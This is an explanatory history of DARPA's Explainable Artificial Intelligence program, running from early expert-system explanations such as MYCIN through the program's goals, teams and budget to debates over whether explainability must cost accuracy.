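# DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence program, 2017 to 2021

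## Explanation in AI before 2015

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on AI systems whose outputs people can understand and question. From May 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran a program under that name. DARPA paid eleven teams from universities and companies to build machine-learning systems that could explain themselves to users, and a twelfth team to study the psychology of explanation. The program was based on the idea that if a model provided reasons for its outputs and an interface presented them well, people would understand the system, rely on it only when it was right, and manage it better.

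In the 1970s, researchers began building programs that explained their own conclusions, and by the early 1980s they knew much about what those explanations lacked.

### Replaying the rules

The best-known of the early programs is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, in which its builders encoded specialists' knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules. Under one rule, being round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) is strong evidence, 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1, that a bacterium is *Neisseria*. The program worked backward from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked up the rules that could settle the goal, turned their unknown conditions into new goals, and prompted the physician for any facts it needed about the patient.

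MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the MYCIN group, recounts that Edward Shortliffe had added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. At its weekly meetings, the group realized that displaying the rule in English would partly answer a physician who wondered why the program needed certain information. Randall Davis then turned the command into two commands, WHY and HOW.

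*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. During each consultation, the program stored a "history tree" that recorded every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and why any rule had failed. The WHY command moved up the tree toward the main goal, and the HOW command moved down toward the evidence. The rules were built from only about 60 standard building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English without a programmer writing the explanation in advance.

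An invented example, far smaller than anything in MYCIN, shows the form. Suppose a program for diagnosing cars has blamed a flat battery. Its trace might read:

1. Goal: find the fault. Rule 12: if the battery is weak and the engine does not turn, the fault is a flat battery.
2. Subgoal: find the state of the battery. Rule 7: if the headlights are dim, the battery is weak (0.8).
3. The headlights are dim (user's answer to question 1), so the battery is weak (0.8).
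4. The engine does not turn (user's answer to question 2).
5. Conclusion from Rule 12: the fault is a flat battery (0.8).

If a user typed WHY when the program asked about headlights, it would show Rule 7, and if the user typed WHY again, it would show Rule 12. If the user asked HOW the program had concluded that the battery was weak, it would show Rule 7 and the user's own answer. In a session that Scott and colleagues published, the user asks how the program established a staining result, and the program replies that the user had supplied it.

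A rule-based system's trace comes from the same rules that produced the answer, so it cannot misrepresent them. This accuracy was hard to achieve with later methods.

### What the trace left out

When the MYCIN group surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a clinical consulting program. It was less clear whether a trace of the program's reasoning met that requirement.

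William Swartout studied explanation at MIT with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked about method, such as how the program calculated a target level of the drug, and the existing explanations could answer those questions. One was unsure whether "stable" kidney function included kidneys that were abnormal but not changing. Others asked for a justification, such as why the dose should be reduced temporarily. Swartout answered in person that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could not have given that answer. The trials were informal and had no formal analysis, so they provide evidence of the kinds of question that arise but little evidence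 of how common each kind is.

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout attributed the problem to how people write programs. A programmer uses medical knowledge to decide that high blood calcium calls for a smaller dose. The program needs only the resulting instruction to run, so the programmer leaves out the reason. The car trace also omits the reason Rule 7 works, which is that the headlights and the starter motor draw on the same battery.

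Traces also contained too much detail. The advisor's account of how it had checked for a thyroid condition listed several bookkeeping steps that moved the condition from one list to another, but it never plainly stated that the dose would go down.

Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that generated the program automatically and stored the missing reasons as it did so. XPLAIN started from an abstract goal (administer digitalis) and broke it into smaller steps, using a stock of medical facts and general principles. One principle was that if some factor makes a drug's harmful effects worse, a patient with that factor should get less of the drug. XPLAIN kept the whole tree of refinements, so it could look up the fact and the principle behind a step when a physician asked for a justification. Swartout (1983) reported that rebuilding major portions of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor this way improved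 its explanations. The drawback was that someone had to write down the facts and principles first.

William Clancey reached a similar conclusion through work on GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Clancey had assumed that rules taken from experts would make sense to learners. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), Clancey's paper, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule omits this reason, which a student needs even though a physician may not.

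MYCIN's strategy was missing too. The order in which the program considered possibilities often depended only on the order in which its builders had typed in the rules, so a student who asked why one question came before another could get no medically useful answer. Adding the missing knowledge raised another problem, because a causal explanation has no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for example, quickly leads to the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey concluded that the right depth depends on the purpose of the explanation and on what the listener already knows. He returned to these lessons decades later as a member of the DARPA program's psychology team.

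Physicians did not take up MYCIN, and the reasons went beyond the quality of its explanations. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a history and literature review by the same psychology team, lists practical obstacles: hospital wards had no computer terminals, staff had to enter patient data by hand, and a consultation took 20 minutes. Interest in expert systems faded, and the review describes roughly two decades from the early 1990s as an "Explainability Winter" with little new research.

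During those years, some groups applied the older methods in new settings, and one used the phrase that DARPA later adopted. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes an "Explainable AI (XAI)" feature in Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army officers. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in urban combat. Afterward the player can replay the mission, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about the platoon's task, the status of that task, and the platoon's organization, casualties and ammunition. The answers come from a log of how the software divided each order into smaller tasks. For example, the answer to a question about a platoon's mission might be that it is clearing a building in two steps, by securing the perimeter and then assaulting.

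Swartout's problem remained, since the software could not explain to a trainee why the perimeter comes first. Its task descriptions gave the order of the steps but no reason for it. The developers also removed explanations of what smaller units were doing, partly because these exposed behavior that departed from Army doctrine. An Army evaluation in 2003 found that 60 percent of soldiers thought the game had high training value, but it reported nothing on the explanations.

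### Why learned models broke the method

MYCIN and Full Spectrum Command could produce traces because people had written their rules and named everything in them. By 2015 the most capable systems were no longer built this way. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the program, attributes their opacity partly to AI's success. In machine learning, programmers supply examples or a way of keeping score, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs are good enough.

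A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, for instance a photograph to "cat" or "dog". Many classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a nonlinear function and passes one number to the next layer. An image classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs a score for each category. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the scores with the correct labels and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error.

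A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards instead of labels. In a video game, it might receive the current screen, choose a move and gain or lose points. Over many games, training makes the moves that led to higher totals more likely. The resulting rule for choosing an action in each situation is called the agent's policy. In the systems that concerned DARPA, the policy was often a neural network. Since a reward may arrive long after the move that produced it, an observer with a full record of play still cannot tell what a particular move was for.

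Researchers call such a model a black box: an observer can see what goes in and what comes out, but cannot make sense of what happens between. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, who took part in the program, use apartment rents to illustrate the difficulty. With rounder numbers than theirs, suppose a model predicts monthly rent in dollars, with area in square meters, as

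rent = 10 × area + 50 × bedrooms + 200

Anyone can read this. Each extra square meter adds 10 dollars and each bedroom adds 50. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, propose exactly this ability as the test of an intelligible model: a person can predict how a change in an input will change the output. Now let the model compute two intermediate variables first:

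z₁ = 5 × area + 10 × bedrooms

z₂ = 5 × area − 5 × bedrooms

rent = 4 × z₁ − 2 × z₂ + 200

For 60 square meters and two bedrooms, z₁ is 320, z₂ is 290 and the rent is 900 dollars, as before. The two models give the same rent for every apartment, but the second is much harder to interpret. Area raises z₂, and z₂ lowers the rent, so a reader who looked only at that path would conclude that bigger apartments cost less. Adding the effects of both paths, 4 × 5 − 2 × 5, recovers the 10 dollars per square meter.

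Here a little algebra can still recover a single value for the effect of area, but in a neural network it can't, because each unit applies a nonlinear function. Suppose the model also subtracts 300 from z₂ and replaces any negative result with zero, a common choice of function. In a two-bedroom apartment, an extra square meter now adds 20 dollars up to 62 square meters and 10 dollars beyond that. The effect of area no longer has a single value, even with only two intermediate variables. Druce and colleagues point out that a deep network may have thousands or millions.

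A programmer can still print a trace of a neural network that is as faithful as MYCIN's, but it will be a very long list of multiplications and additions on unnamed quantities. Swartout's users had complained, in effect, that a readable trace lacked reasons. Neural networks didn't provide a readable trace either, so Mueller and colleagues expected the new generation of researchers to have trouble producing even the explanations that their predecessors had found inadequate in the early 1980s.

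### The tools of 2015 and early 2016

Researchers had begun to respond before DARPA issued its call, which cites several of their methods as promising but none as a complete solution. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published pictures showing which patterns in an image activated a given unit of an image classifier. They made these pictures by "deconvolution", running the network's operations approximately in reverse from the unit back to the pixels. Saliency maps are a related method. They are heat maps that show which parts of an input most affected the model's output.

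Bayesian rule lists are models that people can read directly, rather than black boxes. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm that learns short if-then lists from data, favoring those with few rules and few conditions. Its list for passengers on the *Titanic* gives men a 21 percent chance of survival, anyone else in third class 44 percent, anyone else in first class 96 percent, and the remaining passengers 88 percent.

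LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, works on any black-box classifier without replacing it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many variants of one input, for example by deleting words from a text, and record the classifier's output for each. They then fit a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original, and limit it to a few words so that people can read it. In their best-known demonstration, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" correctly sorted 94 percent of the messages held back from training. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

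Accuracy figures had hidden this fault, which a reader could spot at once. However, the explanation describes a second model that only approximates the classifier near one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even at that scale, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME's sampling and fitting introduce further uncertainties.

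## 2015 to 2017: why DARPA started the program and how it was set up

DARPA formulated the program in 2015, according to the website of XAITK, the software toolkit the program left behind. The agency published its call for proposals on August 10, 2016, briefed interested researchers the next day, and accepted proposals until November 1.

David Gunning managed the program from DARPA's Information Innovation Office. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 account he wrote with Aha, he had more than 30 years of experience in AI development and master's degrees in computer science and cognitive psychology, and on an earlier tour at DARPA he had managed the project that produced Siri, now Apple's voice assistant. Matt Turek later took over as program manager and had become the office's deputy director by the time of *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at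 the DOD*, a 2024 interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### Why explanation, and for whom

In its call, DARPA described opacity as a by-product of AI's success. Systems with traceable reasoning, such as MYCIN, were too expensive to build and handled real-world complexity poorly. The learned models that replaced them were opaque but worked better, so going back to hand-written rules would have meant giving up those gains in performance.

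DARPA predicted that AI systems would be of limited use to the military if they could not explain themselves. It supported this prediction with two scenarios but no data. In one, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm that searches huge collections of video and other records. Some recommendations are false alarms, and the algorithm may get worse over time as new data become less like its training examples. The analyst must decide which items deserve more work and which to report as evidence. In the other scenario, an operator tests a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and must decide how to use it on future missions, including missions and conditions its designers never planned for.

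Unlike a programmer, who can respond to a fault by changing the code or retraining the model, an analyst or operator who did not build the system can usually only decide whether to rely on its output, so an explanation has to help with that decision. For this reason, DARPA told bidders that it cared most about an autonomous system's higher-level choices and much less about its low-level motor control. Gunning told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that commercial users can often do without knowing how an AI system reached its answer, but that some government, military and medical users cannot.

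DARPA's leaders also worried about the kinds of mistakes that learned models made. *A New Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported remarks that Arati Prabhakar, then the agency's director, made at a public event in May 2016. Prabhakar said the best systems could beat people at analyzing images, but when they fail, "they're wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong." An operator's experience with human colleagues is therefore little help in predicting where such a system will fail.

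DARPA described the program's purpose to Congress slightly differently. Its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) states that the aim is for developers, users and senior leaders to feel confident enough to deploy AI systems. The call had asked for appropriate trust, which includes not relying on a system when it is wrong. These aims can conflict, because a good explanation of a bad recommendation should make the user less confident.

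### The cat and the six questions

Gunning presented the goal as a before-and-after diagram. The first version, from August 2016, showed only an unspecified "decision or recommendation". By November 2017 DARPA was using a photograph of a cat. In the top half of the diagram, labeled "today", training data go into a learning process that produces a learned function. Given the photograph, the function outputs "This is a cat (p = .93)", where the number is the system's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Beside it stands a user who has a task to do and six questions. The cat examples after each question below are illustrations:

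- "Why did you do that?" The user wants the reasons for this one answer.
- "Why not something else?" Perhaps the animal could be a fox, and the user wants to know what ruled that out.
- "When do you succeed?" The system might do well on clear daylight photographs.
- "When do you fail?" It might miss cats seen from behind, with no whiskers in view.
- "When can I trust you?" The user has to judge whether the photograph at hand is of a kind that the system handles well.
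- "How do I correct an error?" If the system calls a fox a cat, the user wants a way to stop it from happening again.

In the bottom half, labeled "tomorrow", a new learning process produces an explainable model, and an explanation interface tells the user that the animal is a cat because it has fur, whiskers and claws. The interface also shows a picture of a feature that supports the answer. Six statements replace the questions, including "I understand why not" and "I know when you'll fail".

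The sample explanation answers only the first question, because a list of one cat's features doesn't show how the system will do on other photographs. DARPA ranked explaining single decisions as the most basic capability, explaining a model's overall strengths and weaknesses as more advanced, and letting users find and correct mistakes as the most sophisticated. It expected correction to be beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time, and labeled it "extra credit" in the slides it showed to bidders.

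All six statements describe what the user knows, so a team could not show they were true by inspecting its own software. The program would have to run experiments on people.

Because of this focus on the user, DARPA also wanted each team to build the model and the interface together. It expected teams to combine a machine-learning group with a group in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. As an example of a good interface, the call cites 2015 work by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who set out principles of explanation, built a prototype from them and tested how well its explanations worked. Their system explained only a very simple text classifier. DARPA wanted interfaces for much more complex models, with a dialogue that let users explore an explanation in more detail. According to Gunning and Aha, the agency chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or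 "transparent" partly to signal its interest in the psychology of explanation.

### Three ways to get an explainable model

The call describes three strategies for producing explainable models and lets bidders propose others. DARPA believed that the most accurate methods tended to be the least explainable, so it planned to fund a range of techniques for later developers to choose from.

Deep explanation means changing or extending a neural network so that it yields explanations. DARPA suggested choosing a network's training data, its layers and the measure of error that training reduces with explanation in mind. Besides the deconvolution pictures of Zeiler and Fergus, the call cites methods for attaching named concepts to units inside a network, which researchers had used to describe events in videos. It also cites a method based on image captioning, in which a second network learns to write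 a reason for the first network's answer. In one example from Gunning's slides, the system identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white coloring and the red spot on its crown.

Interpretable models have a structure that a person can read. The call's examples include:

- Bayesian rule lists, the short if-then lists that Letham and colleagues had learned from data.
- Bayesian Program Learning, which represents a handwritten character as a small program of pen strokes.
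- Causal models, which record which variables affect which others.
- Stochastic grammars, which describe something such as a human figure as parts made of smaller parts, with a probability for each way of combining them.

DARPA wanted such methods in the program even if they performed less well.

In model induction, researchers treat a trained model as a black box, experiment with its inputs and outputs, and fit an approximate model that people can understand. DARPA's call for proposals gave LIME as an example. DARPA also suggested richer versions that would use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. It valued model induction because the approach could apply to almost any machine-learning system, including ones already in use.

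These strategies differ in how far a user can trust the explanation to be true. With a rule list, as with MYCIN, the user reads the same rules that produced the answer. A second network that writes reasons, or an approximate model fitted from outside, may give a reason that sounds right but played no part in the original system's decision. For example, it may cite a red spot that the bird does have but the classifier ignored. DARPA's initial list of measures had no separate check for this, but it included tests of whether users could predict what a system would do, and false explanations should make those predictions worse.

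### The three waves of AI

John Launchbury became director of Gunning's office in September 2015. In a talk published in text form by Technica Curiosa as *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he placed research like this in a larger history of AI, which he divided into three waves.

The first wave was handcrafted knowledge, which experts wrote down as rules. Launchbury's example was TurboTax, a program that applies the tax code to a person's finances. Such systems reason well about narrow problems, but they cannot learn and they perceive the world poorly. In 2004, DARPA held a race for self-driving vehicles across about 150 miles of desert. No vehicle got further than eight miles, partly because their vision systems could not tell a dark rock from a shadow. Five vehicles finished the 2005 race, after the teams began using machine learning.

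That change belongs to the second wave, statistical learning, which includes neural networks. Launchbury rated these systems as good at perceiving and learning but capable of only minimal reasoning. He called them "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". In one of his examples, an engineer altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and an image classifier identified it as a gibbon with 99 percent certainty.

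The third wave, which Launchbury called contextual adaptation, was still mostly in the future. Its systems would build explanatory models of the things they dealt with. He too used a cat as an example. A second-wave classifier's explanation would be that "cat" had the highest calculated probability, whereas a third-wave system would point to the ears, paws and fur. His other example was handwriting. A statistical system might need 50,000 or 100,000 examples to read it well, but a system with a model of how a hand forms each digit could learn from one or two. It would tell a 4 from a 9 by comparing the image with its model of each, and a user could follow that comparison.

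In this account, explanation is a by-product of a new kind of AI. Much of DARPA's program had a nearer goal, which was to make second-wave methods explainable through deep explanation and model induction. Only some of the interpretable models, such as Bayesian Program Learning, come close to what Launchbury described. DARPA still presented the whole program as third-wave research. Prabhakar's slides, *Powerful But Limited*, used the same cat diagram and put "Explainable AI" first in a list of third-wave technologies. DARPA's program page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, listed the program among a handful that the agency expected to enable third-wave systems.

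Launchbury recalled in *The Trajectory of AI*, a talk from 2023, that he started speaking of three waves in 2015 to put his office's research portfolio into context. DARPA formulated the program the same year, but the dates are too coarse to show which came first. The wave scheme existed before the call, so it was not invented afterwards as a justification. But the technical part of the call never mentions waves and uses the simpler contrast between traceable and opaque systems. The text of Launchbury's earlier talk appeared in March 2017, four months after bidding had closed.

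The framing became more prominent in September 2018, during the explainable AI program's second year, when DARPA announced a campaign called AI Next. DARPA (2018) promised more than $2 billion over several years for new and existing programs, and listed the inability to explain results among the faults of second-wave AI. Not all of the money was an increase, because the plan would include all of DARPA's AI investments, as the agency's director, Steven Walker, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*.

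Explanation also became more prominent in DARPA's scheme of AI waves, which the agency's deputy director relabeled "describe", "recognize" and "explain" in a set of slides, *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Highnam, 2018). Highnam said in *Algorithmic Warfare*, an article carried by DSIAC, a Defense Department information center, that the agency still had much to do on the second wave. Two of AI Next's three thrusts were making second-wave systems more robust and applying them to new problems, and the third was research on third-wave technologies.

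*Third Wave AI?* (2018), a post on the philosophy of mind blog Conscious Entities, called the research timely but objected that the first wave "smooshes together a messy history" of very different approaches. The history of explanation supports this objection, since MYCIN and XPLAIN would both belong to the first wave but only XPLAIN could justify a step in its reasoning. Calling the third wave "explain" also obscures that both programs produced explanations decades earlier.

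The boundary between Launchbury's second and third waves has since blurred too. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) still placed the field in the second wave because the leading models learn statistical associations from very large datasets, but these models now reason far better than Launchbury's 2017 rating suggests.

### Problems, phases and teams

DARPA split the work into two technical areas. Teams in the first would build explainable systems, each with a model and an interface. A single team in the second would summarize what psychologists knew about explanation and turn it into a computational model that could predict which explanations would work. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) won the contract for the second area. The government assigned evaluation to the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) without competition, and David Aha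 led the work there.

The development teams could choose one or both of two "challenge problems", which correspond to the analyst and the operator in the call:

- In data analytics, a system learns to classify events in video, images, text and other records. In DARPA's illustration, it flags a scene as two trucks being loaded and explains why, and the analyst decides whether to pursue the lead.
- In autonomy, a system learns by reinforcement how to carry out missions in a simulator, for example as a drone. It explains its behavior in a review afterward, and the operator decides which tasks to delegate to it in future.

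The call set out a four-year schedule. Phase 1 would last 18 months from May 2017, and teams would demonstrate their systems on test problems of their own choosing. Phase 2 would last 30 months, and teams would work on common problems defined by the evaluator. The last deliverable was a set of software libraries and toolkits. DARPA asked for source code along with the finished programs, and encouraged open-source licenses so that others could reuse and recombine the parts.

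The agency had expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams and chose 11. The table, based on Gunning and Aha's summary, shows the plans from early in the program.

| Lead organization | Explainable model | Explanation interface | Problem area |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Neural networks made of readable modules, plus extra networks trained to explain | Explanations that come directly from the model, and others that take the user's beliefs into account | Both |
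| Charles River Analytics | Causal model learned by experimenting on a trained system | Narratives generated from the causal model | Both |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Graphs of parts, causes and events, built on neural-network features | Explanations at three levels: component parts, causes and counterfactuals, and usefulness | Both |
| Oregon State University | Human-written programs in which reinforcement learning settles marked choices | Pictures and text to help test pilots decide whether to accept a system | Autonomy |
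| Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) | Neural networks linked to a model of human cognition | Interactive displays, with a module for refining and training the system | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | New reinforcement-learning methods with more understandable policies | Interactive explanations of an agent's behavior | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Neural networks that show which evidence they attend to | "Show-and-tell": visual evidence with a written justification | Data analytics |
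| Raytheon BBN Technologies | Neural networks with concept names attached to single units | Arguments from statements, highlighted images, similar cases and rejected alternatives | Data analytics |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Probabilistic logic models that permit efficient calculation | Decision diagrams that users can explore and correct | Data analytics |
| Texas A&M University | Simple models trained to mimic neural networks | Interactive displays with heat maps and topic clusters | Data analytics |
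| Rutgers University | Selection of the training examples that best convey a model's inference | The selected examples | Data analytics |

The three strategies overlap. DARPA's November 2017 slides list six teams under deep explanation, including Charles River Analytics, whose method they also describe as model induction. Each team also chose its own combination of model, interface and test problem, so any of these choices could explain a difference in how well two teams' users understood their systems. The common problems planned for Phase 2 would have removed the difference in test problems.

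The budget document that DARPA sent to Congress in 2018 lists $11.1 million for the program in fiscal 2017, which began in October 2016. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for fiscal 2018, $18.8 million for fiscal 2019 and a request for about $26 million for fiscal 2020. The first three years total roughly $47 million. In 2016, DARPA had told bidders to expect $800,000 to $2 million a year for each development team. For eleven teams, that is $8.8 million to $22 million a year, not counting the psychology team and the evaluation.

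## The claimed trade-off between performance and explainability, 2016 to 2026

DARPA funded many kinds of model partly because it believed there was a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The program's best-known figure, which DARPA showed to bidders in August 2016, is a chart of this trade-off. Prediction accuracy is on the vertical axis and explainability is on the horizontal axis, and accuracy falls on the chart as explainability rises. Deep learning is at the top left, and decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple tests, are at the bottom right. A simpler version in Turek's July 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, has three methods between them: random forests (large collections of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote), support vector machines (which separate categories by the widest possible gap) and Bayesian networks (graphs of how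 variables affect each other's probabilities).

DARPA labeled the chart "notional", meaning that it was illustrative and not based on data, and gave no dataset, task or units. In its call for proposals, DARPA also described an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, but said only that the best-performing methods are "often" the least explainable. In 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote, a little more cautiously, that there "seems to be" such a tension.

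DARPA used the chart to justify the program's varied portfolio, which it described as a range of options "covering the performance-versus-explainability trade space". The Pentagon's test and evaluation office, DOT&E, repeated this wording in its own description of the program. DARPA also used the chart to set a goal. A slide it showed in November 2017 has the labels "Today" and "Tomorrow" on the same axes, and its stated aim is more explainable models that still perform well. DARPA therefore treated the trade-off as a real limitation of 2016 methods that research could change.

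### Rudin's objections

The best-known critic of the chart is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of the rule-list paper that DARPA's call cites. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reprinted the chart as an example of "blind belief" in a myth. (She credits it to the call, but it comes from the slides for bidders.) She pointed out that nobody had generated it from data and that its axes have no specific meaning. It was also unclear which algorithms it compared. Rudin asked whether it would be fair to judge interpretable models by comparing CART, a standard method for building decision trees that dates from 1984, with a deep network from 2018.

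Newer algorithms can produce smaller and more accurate decision trees. CART picks one question at a time and never goes back to fix a bad choice, whereas GOSDT searches for the tree with the best overall balance of accuracy and size. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares the two on a small, classic test dataset. CART's tree has 16 end points and classifies 69.4 percent of new cases correctly, while GOSDT's has 9 and classifies 73.2 percent correctly. This comparison covers only one dataset. According to the same survey, methods like GOSDT could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no variables in about ten minutes, but the time they need often grows exponentially with the number of variables.

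Rudin next objects that the chart does not reflect how people build models in practice. It looks like the result of running several algorithms once on a fixed dataset. In real projects, analysts examine a model's results, repair the faults they find in the data and train again, and they can do this better with a model they understand. Rudin had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from free-text repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data exposed errors and false assumptions and improved performance significantly, though Rudin gives no figure. The most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few variables.

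This benefits developers first, but DARPA's analyst or drone operator would still gain if the developers' work led to a simpler and more accurate model.

### A three-rule list and a commercial score

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, run on records from Broward County, Florida, produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

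1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, COMPAS and the list have similar rates of correct predictions and of both kinds of error. The list is also easier to use without mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, the chance that all 130 entries on a COMPAS form are right is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27 percent, so almost three in four forms would contain an error.

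The example is limited evidence against DARPA's chart because, as Rudin acknowledges, COMPAS is not a product of machine learning. Experts designed it, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company published the formula. The comparison therefore shows that a secret score was unnecessary, but not that a rule list can match a neural network. On that question, Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted repeat offenses about equally well.

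A 2018 credit-scoring contest offers a more direct test. The company FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and several colleagues instead entered an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each part of the input. It won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes.

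### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin also gave a general reason to expect such results. On many problems, very different models are almost equally accurate. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all models whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best model's, such as one percentage point.

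The argument starts from the fact that data are finite. If a model is right about 700 people out of 1,000, chance in who was sampled could easily move that figure by 1.4 percentage points either way (the standard error, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000)). The data may therefore not be enough to tell whether a model that scores 70 percent is really better than one that scores 69, so many models will count as near-best. If these models also make different predictions from one another, they cover a wide range of possible functions, some of which are probably close to a simple one. A simple model is then likely to be among the near-best.

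This is an argument about likelihood, and Rudin words it that way. It also doesn't say how to find the simple model. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm keeps an extra rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long even for a small dataset, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

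The formula has its own trade-off, since a higher λ gives a shorter list that may make more mistakes. Rudin and colleagues accept that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, especially for very small models, but they deny that sparsity and interpretability are the same thing. They consider a model interpretable if it obeys constraints that help people in a particular field understand it, and those constraints vary by field. Much of the dispute depends on this definition. A downward slope like DARPA's is a reasonable guess if explainability means brevity, but if it means whatever helps a given group of experts, there may be no common axis on which to place the methods.

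### Asking users

Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) asked users which models they found explainable, using five common algorithms and four datasets that covered both low-stakes and high-stakes decisions. Neither DARPA's ordering nor Rudin's reply was based on asking users. The study's results didn't fit the usual straight-line trade-off, and the researchers concluded that advice based on theory doesn't carry over from one application to another.

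The same group reported two more experiments in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022). They first combined the rankings in earlier publications, including DARPA's, into a single ordering from most accurate and least explainable to least accurate and most explainable: deep neural networks, ensembles such as random forests, support vector machines, decision trees, and linear regression. In the first experiment, they trained a model of each type on a simpler and a more complex dataset, measured its accuracy, and had users rate how well they could understand it. Based on users' ratings, the trade-off was "much less gradual" than the curve suggests, and it changed with the situation, for example with the complexity of the data. In the second experiment, they added explanations to the most accurate model. These could make it more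 explainable to users, but how much depended on the type of explanation.

Both studies measured perceived explainability, but a user can find a model clear and still misunderstand it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested comprehension directly. People read information more accurately from charts of which inputs mattered, and from pictures of where the model's decision changes, than from a display of the model's structure. Although that display contained complete information about the model, people who saw it first did not do consistently better on the explanations that followed. These results challenge the view, shared by DARPA and Rudin, that a model is more explainable when its structure is open to view.

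### Images and games

Most of the evidence against the chart comes from tables in which each column, such as age or number of prior offenses, means something by itself. DARPA's teams worked mostly with photographs, video and simulated worlds, including the strategy game StarCraft II. A short rule about the brightness of a few pixels can't tell a truck from a car, and people would learn little from reading it. Rudin and colleagues agree that neural networks have the advantage on such raw data.

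The Rashomon argument is also weaker for images and speech. Rudin treats similar performance across many different algorithms as a sign that a problem has a large set of good models, and she notes that the choice of algorithm does affect performance in these domains.

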